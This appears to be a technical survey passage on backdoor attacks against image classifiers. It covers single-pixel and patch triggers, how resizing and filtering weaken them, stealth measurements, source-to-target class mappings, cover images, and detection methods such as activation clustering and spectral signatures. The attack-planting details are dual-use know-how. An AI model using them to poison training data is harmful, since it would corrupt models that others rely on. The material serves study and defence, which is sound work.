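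Gu and colleagues also examined the first layer of the all-to-all models, which has 16 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights. In both the single-pixel and the pattern model, some filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. This supports the idea that the network had learned a separate detector for the trigger, but they identified the filters by eye and did not report removing them to see whether the backdoor stopped working. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign models, where the trigger appears at many sizes and angles.

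### Single pixels in colour photographs

MNIST is an easy setting for a single-pixel trigger because the corner is black in every clean image. A photograph can have any colour at any position, so a fixed bright pixel may look like sky or snow. Three older studies tested whether one pixel could still work.

#### CIFAR-10 and house numbers

Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, used 32 by 32 pixel colour images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs with the digits 0 to 9. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue channel to 0 in every training and validation image of one class, such as airplanes in CIFAR-10, without changing any labels. At test time they made the same change to images of a second class to see whether the model would misclassify them.

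The table shows what percentage of the second class's test images each network misclassified. The honest columns are for networks trained on the original data.

| Network | CIFAR-10, honest | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, honest | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7 | 87.2 | 12.9 | 91.4 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.5 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
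| ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-18 adapted for small images | 4.7 | 74.1 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 68.1 |

The pixel had a large effect on most of the networks. These figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense, though, because they count every wrong answer, including answers other than the first class. The honest networks also appear to have been tested on unmarked images, so the comparison changes both the model and the pixel. Testing the honest networks on the stamped images would have separated the two, although changing one colour channel of one pixel would probably have had little effect on those networks.

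The standard ResNet-18 was much less affected than the others. Alberti and colleagues suggest the cause is the mismatch between the small images and the larger ones the network was designed for, which they also blame for its poor accuracy on CIFAR-10. This explanation doesn't fit SVHN, where the untampered ResNet-18 was as accurate as the better networks but the tampered one was still the least affected.

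This attack also differs from an ordinary backdoor in its effect on clean images. Because every training airplane has the altered pixel, the network may learn to rely on it and fail on airplanes without it. Alberti and colleagues treated such failures as part of the intended result. Validation accuracy looked normal only because they had altered the validation images too. A customer with a few unaltered photographs of airplanes could have noticed these failures.

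#### ImageNet

Alberti and colleagues expected single-pixel triggers to work less well on larger images. Their preliminary experiments on part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, suggested that an attacker would need to change more pixels. Two years later, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) got a single-pixel trigger to work on the full dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

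In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker changes the training code and leaves the stored images alone. During training, the code adds the one-pixel trigger to images in memory, labels them "hen", and balances this second task against the ordinary one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from a trained ResNet18 and ran the altered code for five more passes through the data. Accuracy on clean images fell from 69.1% to 68.9%, while the share of triggered images that the model labelled "hen" rose from 0% to 99%. A nine-pixel pattern did little better, also reaching 99% and leaving clean accuracy at 69.1%.

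The two ImageNet results are compatible because the attackers had different amounts of control. The "hen" attack changed the labels and adjusted the training process, whereas Alberti and colleagues could only alter one class of correctly labelled images. The success of the "hen" attack does not show that poisoning a few hundred files would plant a single-pixel backdoor in an ImageNet model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that white pixels make poor triggers in Arctic photographs. An average success rate over all the test images can hide this. If the trigger turns a pixel white, the tester can group the stamped images by the pixel's original brightness and report the success rate for each group.

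Another experiment used one darkened pixel to switch a model from counting faces to identifying four chosen people. The model identified them with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% before the attack. The 62% probably reflects the difficulty of recognising faces more than any failure to detect the pixel. In the ImageNet test, the model only had to answer "hen" when the pixel was present.

#### TrojanZoo and newer work

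Pang and colleagues compared seven attack methods with a solid single-pixel trigger, allowing each to reduce clean accuracy by up to 5%. Success rates differed widely between methods. The rate was 77.7% for an attack that uses reflections as triggers, 90.0% for one that trains the model to hide internal signs of the backdoor, and 99.7% for one that adjusts the trigger and the model together. When the attacks succeeded, the models' average confidence in the target class was at least 0.96.

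Pang and colleagues report that a single pixel is often enough, with success rates above 95%. However, the 5% allowance is generous, because it would let an attacker reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, a far larger loss than in the digit experiment. Pang and colleagues also conclude that a single pixel can change the answers of backdoored models on many images, but not those of clean models. They list success rates only for backdoored models, so readers cannot use those rates to check the claim about clean models.

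For larger triggers, the arrangement of the pixels can matter more than their number. In most of the attacks, enlarging a faint square from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success rate by less than 10%. But when Pang and colleagues scattered the nine pixels of a 3 by 3 square, the success rate of the basic BadNets attack rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. Scattering the pixels slightly lowered the success rates of two stronger attacks, which had reached 100% with the square.

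In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested a small BadNets patch with far fewer poisoned images than earlier work, only 0.3% of the training set. Its success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on CIFAR-100, and 94.0% and 86.7% on Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, two smaller versions of ImageNet. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the patch also reached 100% on a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutional layers. The single-pixel results above all come from convolutional networks, so they may not apply equally well to transformers.

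### Shifting and resizing the trigger

An attack success rate applies to a trigger at a particular position in an image of a particular size. A small change to the position or image size can greatly change the rate.

Xiang and colleagues found that shifting a fixed pattern severely weakened its effect. They pasted a small picture of a butterfly into the bottom-left corner of training photographs of deer and labelled these "horse". They then stamped 1,000 test photographs of deer in each of four ways.

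| Position of the butterfly in the test images | Labelled "horse" |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random position in each image | 4.1% |

With 1,000 images per test, the gap between the row and column shifts is much too large to result from the chance choice of photographs. But it comes from a single trained model, and another model might be more sensitive to rows than to columns. The 4.1% may be close to no effect, since deer and horses look alike and a clean model would also confuse some of them. Testing a clean model on the same images would show how much of the 4.1% is due to the trigger.

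The weakness came from training with the butterfly in a fixed position. When Xiang and colleagues varied its position in the training images, it reached 98.0% at random positions in the test images. Training programs often shift or crop images at random to improve accuracy, which could make a trigger less dependent on its exact position or prevent the network from learning it reliably.

A butterfly covers many pixels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about single-pixel triggers. A tester can measure the effect directly by moving the pixel one step in each direction and recording the success rate at each position.

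#### The effect of averaging

Shrinking an image can weaken a trigger even when the trigger is in the correct position. One method halves the width and height by replacing each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. If black is 0 and white is 1, a single white pixel on a black background becomes (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. A white 2 by 2 square that lines up with the blocks keeps its full brightness because all four values are 1.

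| Trigger on a black background | Result after 2 by 2 averaging |
|---|---|
| One white pixel | One pixel at 0.25 |
| White 2 by 2 square, aligned with the blocks | One pixel at 1 |
| The same square, one column out of line | Two pixels at 0.5 |
| The same square, one row and one column out of line | Four pixels at 0.25 |
| Black and white checkerboard with cells of one pixel | Even grey at 0.5 |

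If a pixel has value v on a background of value b, averaging blocks of k by k pixels gives b + (v − b)/k². A white pixel on mid-grey therefore drops to 0.625 after 2 by 2 averaging, and one on black drops to about 0.06 after 4 by 4 averaging. A checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts the same amount across neighbouring pixels disappears completely if no values were clipped.

The arithmetic gives the pixel's remaining brightness, but only a test can show whether the model still responds to it. The tester can set the pixel to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and measure the success rate at each level. The tester should also stamp some images before resizing and others afterwards, because an uploaded file may go through resizing while a digital test image may not.

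Other processing can remove a single-pixel trigger. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 block centred on it. One white pixel on black vanishes because eight of the nine values are 0. A white 2 by 2 square also vanishes, because no block contains more than four white pixels, but a 3 by 3 square leaves a cross of five white pixels. Alberti and colleagues suggest median filtering as a defence and note that JPEG compression could also erase a single-pixel change.

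Larger patterns often survive resizing. Pang and colleagues shrank triggered images and enlarged them again before classifying them. The success rate of the basic BadNets attack fell by only 2.2 points, from 93.3%. The rate for an attack whose trigger appears at random positions fell by 67.8 points, from 96.7%. The largest drop, 89.9 points, was for an attack that adds a separate module to recognise the exact trigger. Resizing also lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 5 points. The triggers were probably squares of 3 by 3 pixels, so the small drop for BadNets is weak evidence of how well a single-pixel trigger would survive.

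### How conspicuous the backdoor is

A trigger can be hard to see in an image and still cause obvious changes inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues therefore compared ten attacks using measurements in input space, feature space and parameter space.

Input-space measures compare each image with its triggered version. They include the measures of pixel change from the previous section and similarity scores such as SSIM. Feature-space measures use the activations near the end of the network to test whether poisoned images form a separate group. One example is the silhouette score, which compares how close each image is to its own group and to the other group. A score near 1 means that clean and poisoned images are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

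Parameter space concerns the network's internal channels, each of which carries the output of one filter. Tajalli and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify changes in its input, and measure how much the channel's output changes when the trigger appears. A channel that scores high on both is probably part of the backdoor.

The table compares three attacks on ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the whole image. Grond uses correctly labelled images and is designed to keep the backdoor from standing out in the network's weights.

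| Measure | BadNets patch | BppAttack | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| Summed pixel change | 13.2 | 24.6 | 87.6 |
| Euclidean size of the change | 2.84 | 0.525 | 1.62 |
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| Limit on channel amplification | 6.59 | 9.42 | 3.60 |
| Change in channel output | 3.90 | 8.50 | 2.43 |

BppAttack makes the smallest change to the image by Euclidean size, but it has the highest values on both channel measures. Grond has the lowest channel values and the largest summed change. A clean model had an amplification limit of 6.09, so the BadNets patch was barely unusual on that measure and Grond was below normal. An author who calls a trigger "stealthy" should therefore say which measurement supports the claim.

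Low scores can also come from a backdoor that failed. When Tajalli and colleagues used BppAttack on Imagenette with 5% poisoning, the attack had a success rate of 73.6% and changed the channel output by 59.2. With 0.3% poisoning, the success rate was only 1.02%. The model had hardly learned the backdoor, so there was little to detect, and the change was only 0.394, which would look very stealthy on its own. They recommend reading every measure of stealth alongside the attack success rate.

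Some attackers use a weaker trigger in training than in testing, so anyone reporting a measurement also has to specify which version it covers. The trigger in one patch attack had a Euclidean size of 2.06 on the CIFAR-10 training images and 6.77 on the test images. The smaller figure is relevant to inspecting the training data, and the larger one to monitoring the images submitted to a deployed model.

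Averages can also hide a concentrated backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues propose a combined score that divides the trigger's effect on each channel by its effect on the same channel of an honest model, so that a large trigger doesn't score highly just because it changes a lot of the image. They multiply this ratio by the channel's amplification limit and average the products across the last convolutional layer. One attack, which places the backdoor in a single channel per layer, changed the channel output by 413 on CIFAR-10. Its combined score was only 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for the BadNets patch, because the average included many channels that the backdoor did not use.

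## Identifying the source and target classes

A tester who knows the trigger may still not know which classes it affects. To find out, the tester has to stamp it on images of every class and record how the model's predictions change. This gives the class mapping, a list of source classes with the target class for each.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines the mapping as a set A of pairs (s, t), where s is a source class and t is its target. In the digit example, A = {(1, 5)}. No class can be its own target, and no source class can appear in two pairs, because the training labels would contradict each other if the same pixel had to turn 1s into both 5s and 7s.

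The definition puts no condition on triggered images from classes outside A. An attacker who wants the pixel to turn 1s into 5s may not care what it does to 7s, and the pixel may well affect them too.

### Types of class mapping

A one-to-one mapping has one source class and one target class. The 90 single-pixel digit attacks by Gu and colleagues are one-to-one, as is an attack in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label automobiles as trucks. Gu and colleagues call theirs "single target" attacks, which is ambiguous because an attack that maps every class to 5 also has a single target.

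A several-to-one mapping sends some of the other classes to the target, and an all-to-one mapping sends all of them. NIST included both in its traffic-sign collection, where triggers affect one, two or all classes and the metadata give each model's target class. *L-RED* compares one, three and nine source classes on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the attack with nine sources is all-to-one. With a faint 2 by 2 square as the trigger, the number of source classes made little difference to the success rate, which was 93.1% with one, 91.1% with three and 91.9% with nine.

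In an all-to-all mapping, each class has its own target. Gu and colleagues used the next digit up as the target, with 9 going to 0. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) write this rule as f(T(x)) = (y + 1) mod K, where y is the true class, K is the number of classes and "mod" returns the count to 0 after the last class. Xiang, Xiong and Li assigned the targets at random and also tested intermediate mappings, such as five source classes going to five targets. Mappings with many targets can be hard to plant. On Imagenette, their patch attacks with eight or ten source-target pairs mostly failed, so they left those models out of their results.

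A random-target attack has no fixed target. In one of their traffic-sign attacks, Gu and colleagues gave each stamped training image a randomly chosen wrong label. Such an attack doesn't fit the definition of A, because one source class can have several targets.

In an attacker-selectable attack, the attacker picks the target when submitting the image. Doan and colleagues trained a trigger generator that takes an image x and a chosen class c and produces a faint pattern for that pair, so that the classifier f labels the triggered image T(c, x) as c, whichever class is chosen. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several of their experiments. They also mention two earlier attacks with fewer choices, one with up to four targets, selected by varying the strength of the same trigger, and one with three, selected by placing triggers in different colour channels. Someone testing a single-pixel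 trigger should therefore try several brightness levels and each channel, since one setting might reveal only one of the targets.

Some authors only distinguish between class-agnostic triggers, which work whatever the true class, and class-specific triggers, which work only on certain classes. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, most attacks and defences concern the class-agnostic kind. That is still common. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, tested a detector on more than 6,000 backdoored models and found 99% of them. They list the attack modes as all-to-one, all-to-all and clean-label, with no mention of one-to-one. (Clean-label poisoning isn't a class mapping.)

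A detector that does well on all-to-one attacks may miss a one-to-one attack. In the *L-RED* experiments, a detector built on the assumption that every class except the target is a source found all 20 attacks that had nine source classes, but only 4 of the 20 that had one source class.

### The source-by-target table

A tester can determine the mapping of a known trigger with a table that has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. The entry for source s and answer t is

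D(s, t) = P(f(T(x)) = t | y = s) − P(f(x) = t | y = s)

The trigger's effect from class s to class t is the share of stamped images of class s that the model labels t, minus the share it labels t without the trigger. The subtraction removes ordinary mistakes, such as the 3% of unmarked automobiles that a model might already label as trucks.

The table below gives part of the result for the digit example, using invented counts from 1,000 images of each digit. Entries are in percentage points.

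| True digit | Answer 1 | Answer 5 | Answer 7 | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −98.7 | +98.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, because an image added to one answer is removed from another. The −98.7 in the first row is the share of 1s that the model stopped classifying as 1s, and the +98.9 shows that it classified them as 5s instead. If the pixel had caused errors without directing them to one class, the same loss would appear with the gains scattered across the row.

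Each type of mapping produces a recognisable pattern.

| Class mapping | Pattern in the full table |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | One high entry |
| Several-to-one | High entries in one column, in some of the rows |
| All-to-one | High entries in one column, in every row except the target's own |
| All-to-all | One high entry in each row, each in a different column |
| Random target | Large losses of correct answers, with gains in several columns of each row |
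| Attacker-selectable | A separate table for each chosen target, each with high entries in that target's column |

For the next-digit attack, the high entries lie just to the right of the diagonal, with one more in the bottom-left corner for 9s classified as 0s.

In Gu and colleagues' ten by ten grid of digit results, each cell comes from a separate model, trained for that pair of digits and tested on stamped images of its own source digit. The grid looks like a source-by-target table, but such a table describes a single model. The grid doesn't show whether the model trained to turn 1s into 5s also turned 7s into 5s.

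The tester also needs a table for a clean model, because the errors a large sticker causes without a backdoor may be uneven across classes. When Gu and colleagues tested a clean network on signs with a yellow square added, its accuracy dropped by 15.7 points on speed-limit signs but only 3.8 points on warning signs.

Small samples make the entries unreliable. NIST supplies 10 or 20 example images per class with each model. With ten images, one changed prediction moves an entry by 10 percentage points. If none of the ten stamped images is classified as the target class, the 95% Wilson interval still reaches 28%. A tester with so few images can find a source class that the trigger affects strongly, but can't rule out a weaker effect on the others.

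### Averages and the number of possible mappings

Suppose a ten-class model has one target class, and the trigger sends 98% of one class's images, and 2% of the images in each of the other eight non-target classes, to the target. The average over the nine classes is (98 + 8 × 2)/9 = 12.7%. A weak all-to-one backdoor that moves 12.7% of every non-target class has the same average. The table distinguishes the two cases because the target's column contains one 98 and eight 2s in the first and nine 12.7s in the second.

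An average success rate over all classes can hide a trigger that works on only one class, and this problem grows with the number of classes. In a model with 1,000 classes, a trigger that moves 98% of one class's images to the target class and affects no other class has an average success rate of about 0.1%.

A reviewer checking a claim about a trigger must rule out many mappings from source to target classes. How many depends on the number of classes, K, and on which kinds of mapping the reviewer allows.

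| Mappings allowed | Formula | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | K | 10 | 1,000 |
| One-to-one | K(K − 1) | 90 | 999,000 |
| Any set of source classes, one target | K(2^(K−1) − 1) | 5,110 | About 5 × 10^303 |
| Any set of source classes, any fixed targets | K^K − 1 | 9,999,999,999 | 10^3000 − 1 |

If all the sources share one target, such as 5, each of the other nine digits is either a source or not. That gives 2^9 − 1 = 511 combinations, excluding the one with no sources. With ten possible targets, there are 5,110 mappings, including 10 all-to-one and 90 one-to-one mappings. If different sources can have different targets, each of the ten digits can keep its own label or change to one of nine others. That gives 10^10 − 1 mappings, excluding the one in which nothing changes.

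A reviewer who has the trigger can test all these mappings together by stamping it on 1,000 images of each digit, then running the model on those 10,000 images and 10,000 unmarked ones. The number of mappings matters more when the trigger is unknown, because an auditor may then have to search for a trigger separately for each of the 90 source-target pairs.

In a large table, some entries will be high by chance. If one entry in 10,000 were misleadingly high by chance, a table with 999,000 possible pairs would still contain about 100 such entries. The tester can stamp the trigger on new images from the classes with the highest entries and check which results repeat.

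### Traffic signs in BadNets

Gu and colleagues tested one-to-one and random-target attacks on photographs from a car-mounted camera. They used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. The dataset had 8,612 images, and the network sorted traffic signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them near the bottom of the signs and scaled them to each sign's size, but didn't adjust them for its angle. In the one-to-one attack, they labelled stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

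| Model | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Not reported | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

All three attacks worked. The percentages are raw rates, so the entries in a source-by-target table would be somewhat lower. The yellow-square model correctly classified 87.8% of unmarked stop signs, so it classified at most 12.2% of them as speed limits. Its stop-sign-to-speed-limit entry is therefore between 78.1 and 90.3 points, which is still a very large effect.

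Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy on unmarked signs as comparable to the clean network's. But the model with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate than the clean one on unmarked speed-limit signs, the target class of the attack. A customer who checked each class separately might have rejected that model.

For these models, Gu and colleagues added the stickers only to stop signs. The results don't show whether the stickers also made the models classify warning signs as speed-limit signs, so "one-to-one" describes the intended attack but only part of the models' behavior.

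They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it does.

#### The random-target attack

In the random-target attack, the yellow square reduced the backdoored network's average accuracy to 1.3%, while an honest network scored 82.0% on the same stamped signs. The backdoored network's accuracy was below 2% in all three classes, so the backdoor affected each of them.

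Accuracy doesn't show which wrong classes the model predicted. With three classes, each sign has two possible wrong labels, and random labelling in training produces roughly equal numbers of each. The trained model's predictions may not be split equally, because it outputs the class with the highest probability. A slight bias towards "warning" could therefore cause it to classify nearly all the stamped stop signs as warning signs. Gu and colleagues don't report the split. A source-by-target table would show whether the predictions were as mixed as the training labels.

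#### The effect of retraining on new classes

A class mapping applies to a particular model, and retraining can change the classes. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which have five classes. The convolutional layers, which they left unchanged, still responded to the trigger, a yellow square. The table shows how much the trigger changed accuracy on each Swedish class, in percentage points.

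| Swedish class | Network retrained from an honest model | Network retrained from a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.4 | −11.6 |
| Mandatory | −4.8 | −22.3 |
| Prohibitory | −4.3 | −8.3 |
| Warning | −17.3 | −22.6 |
| Other | −2.4 | −17.2 |
| Average | −2.5 | −13.3 |

On average, the square sticker barely lowered the clean network's accuracy, and Gu and colleagues attribute the backdoored network's larger drop to their attack. This explanation holds for mandatory signs, where the backdoor adds about 17 percentage points to the drop. For warning signs, most of the drop also occurs in the clean network, so the sticker itself is probably the main cause.

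Of the three US labels, only "warning" is also a Swedish label, and the retrained layers learned it from Swedish signs. A tester with a description of the US backdoor can reuse the trigger but has to measure the class mapping again.

### Poisoned classes and affected classes

The classes an attacker marks in the training data can differ from the classes the trigger later affects, so a description should list the two sets separately.

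In unchanged-label poisoning, every marked training image belongs to the target class, so the class of these images is never the source class. An auditor who found marked 5s and recorded 5 as the source class would mislead the next tester, who would stamp the trigger on more 5s and see the model label them correctly.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker slightly alters images from the target class so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of images from another class stamped with the trigger. The experiment used 400 altered images, all from the target class. When the attack used one source class, the network classified 69.3% of that class's stamped images as the target class. When it used every other class as a source, the rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% by chance. The training labels would look much the same in both cases.

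#### Spread to unintended classes

The trigger can also affect classes whose training images the attacker never stamped. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this on GTSRB, a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They pasted a small box on training images from one to ten source classes, labelled those images class 0, and trained five models for each setting. They then stamped the box on test images from every class.

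| Source classes | Poisoned images | Source images sent to the target | Images of all classes sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

Poisoning 200 images from one class, 0.5% of the training set, caused the model to assign more than half of all signs with the trigger to the target class. The last column appears to include the source and target classes, but they raise the rate only slightly. If all 43 classes were the same size, the rate for the other 41 would be about 52%. Poisoning more images from the same class slightly increased the trigger's effect on other classes, and taking the same number of images from more classes increased it much more.

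These are averages over the classes, so they have the same weakness as the 12.7% above. A rate of 52% could mean that the trigger worked on about half the images in every class, or on nearly all the images in some classes and almost none in the others.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* reports how triggers affected individual classes in 50 CIFAR-10 models, half with a four-pixel trigger and half with a faint checkerboard. The attack was meant to make the models misclassify only automobiles as trucks. Adding the trigger to images from the other eight classes gave 400 separate rates, one per class in each model. In many models, the trigger also sent large shares of other classes to "truck", which the paper calls "collateral damage". When the paper's detector identified the wrong source class, the trigger had moved more than 88.4% of that class's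 images to the target class.

The paper attributes the spread to some classes looking like the source class. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise the trigger almost independently of the object. They put the trigger on images that belonged to none of the 43 classes, and even the models with one source class and 200 poisoned images assigned 98.7% of those unrelated images to the target. Resemblance to the source class is unlikely to explain that result, though it may help explain why some of the 43 classes are more vulnerable than others.

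The training data also do little to limit the trigger to one class. In the digit example, every image with a bright corner pixel has the label 5, and no training image shows a 7 with a bright pixel. The rule "a bright pixel means 5" therefore fits these images as well as "a 1 with a bright pixel means 5".

#### Cover images

An attacker can limit the trigger's effect on other classes by adding what Tang and colleagues call cover images, which carry the trigger, come from classes outside the source class and have their correct labels. With poisoned images from one source class making up 2% of the training set, adding another 0.1% as cover images reduced the trigger's success rate outside the source class to 12.1%. At 0.7%, the rate was 4.7%, and adding more made no difference. The trigger still moved 96 to 98% of source-class images to the target class.

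Cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, complicate an audit of the training data. An auditor who found every image with a bright corner pixel might see 1s labelled "5" alongside correctly labelled 4s and 7s. Only the digit 1 is a source class here, because the 4s and 7s are there to stop the trigger from working on those digits. The auditor should record the true class and the label of each group of marked images.

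An auditor who has only the finished model can test which digits the trigger affects, but this doesn't show which ones the attacker marked. If the bright pixel turns 95% of 1s and 90% of 7s into 5s, the attacker may have marked both digits or only the 1s.

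## Finding the triggered images

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still have images that carry it. A poisoned training set may contain a few hundred among tens of thousands of clean images, while the operator of a deployed model receives them one at a time. Ordinary photographs vary so much that a search for odd pixels rarely works. Most methods instead use the network's activations, the numbers its inner layers produce for an image. A backdoored network labels both a genuine 5 and a 1 with a bright corner as 5, but it relies on different features in each case, and the activations often differ.

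Two rates describe how well a method works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method that needs no trusted images. The auditor trains a network on the suspect data, poisoned images included, and then works through five steps:

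1. Run every training image through the network and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the images by label, so that everything labelled "5" is in one group.
3. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for a few independent signals that account for most of the variation. Distances between images mean little when each image has thousands of activations.
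4. Split each group in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge them.

The quickest check is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. When poisoned images made up 15% of a digit class, the smaller cluster held 15% of the images. Clean classes usually split more evenly, but the most uneven clean split was 30 to 70, so size alone would not reveal a poisoned group that made up 30% of its class.

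The silhouette score was also only a rough guide. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as when it was clean.

Retraining distinguished poisoned clusters from clean ones most clearly. The auditor removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of images the network assigns to their existing label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster is suspicious if l/p is below 1. The network classifies most genuine 5s as 5s, which makes l/p large, but it classifies most stamped 1s labelled "5" as 1s. In the experiments, l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

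Later papers don't always use the retraining test. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes activation clustering as a silhouette test followed by removal of the smaller cluster. An auditor who reports that activation clustering found nothing should therefore state how they judged the clusters.

In the original tests, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each MNIST class by putting a small pattern in the corner of the digits and labelling each as the next digit up. The method correctly sorted 99.97% of the images as clean or poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than the 90% an auditor would get by calling every image clean. The method also worked almost perfectly when Chen and colleagues merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s.

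The method made no mistakes on traffic signs when poisoned images made up 15% or 33% of a class. Chen and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less, so the experiments don't show how well the method works against an attacker who needs far fewer images.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives each image a score instead of splitting each class in two. The activations of all images labelled "5", treated as points in space, form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. A group of poisoned images that lies apart from the rest can stretch the cloud towards itself, so those images end up far out along the longest direction.

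For each label, the auditor subtracts the average activations from those of each image and finds the direction v along which the results vary most (the top singular vector). The score of image i is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is the image's activations and r̄ is the average for its label. The square makes the score high at both ends of the cloud. The auditor then removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The number to remove from each label is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the auditor thinks possible.

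Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of score separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The proof then requires the squared distance between the averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% to about 24σ at 1%. The method may still work at shorter distances, because the proof gives a sufficient condition and its constants are not the best possible.

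They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger, in random colours and positions. With 250 poisoned images, 5% of the images with one label, the networks assigned the attacker's chosen label to about 90% of triggered test images. After the removal step and retraining, that rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The calculation failed when applied to raw pixels, as activation clustering did.

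The method is better suited to cleaning a dataset than to finding a trigger, because it removes images from every class, poisoned or not. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most one in 15 is poisoned.

Spectral signatures can also miss the poisoned images entirely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* reports a test of the method on poisoned images that keep their labels and show no visible trigger. The method flagged 135 images from a class with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so the main direction of variation in those classes must have reflected something other than the attack.

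### The single-pixel comparison

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on a faint single-pixel trigger. They added 1,000 poisoned airplanes, labelled "bird", to the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20. The trigger raised all three colour channels of one pixel by the same amount, between 0.15 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the pixel's position at random and kept it fixed. Even the weakest version had a high attack success rate.

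They compared the two methods with their own defence, cluster impurity. It models the activations of each class as a set of overlapping clusters and chooses the number of clusters automatically, so a clean class can have several. It then blurs every image by averaging 2 by 2 pixels and classifies it again. Blurring cuts the contrast of a single pixel to a quarter, so many of the poisoned airplanes are classified as airplanes again, while clean birds are mostly still classified as birds. A cluster in which many labels change is probably poisoned.

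The table gives each method's detection rate, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Change to the pixel | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.3%, 50% | 62.2%, 5.7% | 96.2%, 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 48.3%, 50% | 69.1%, 4.0% | 98.0%, 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 47.4%, 50% | 76.3%, 4.0% | 97.9%, 0.3% |
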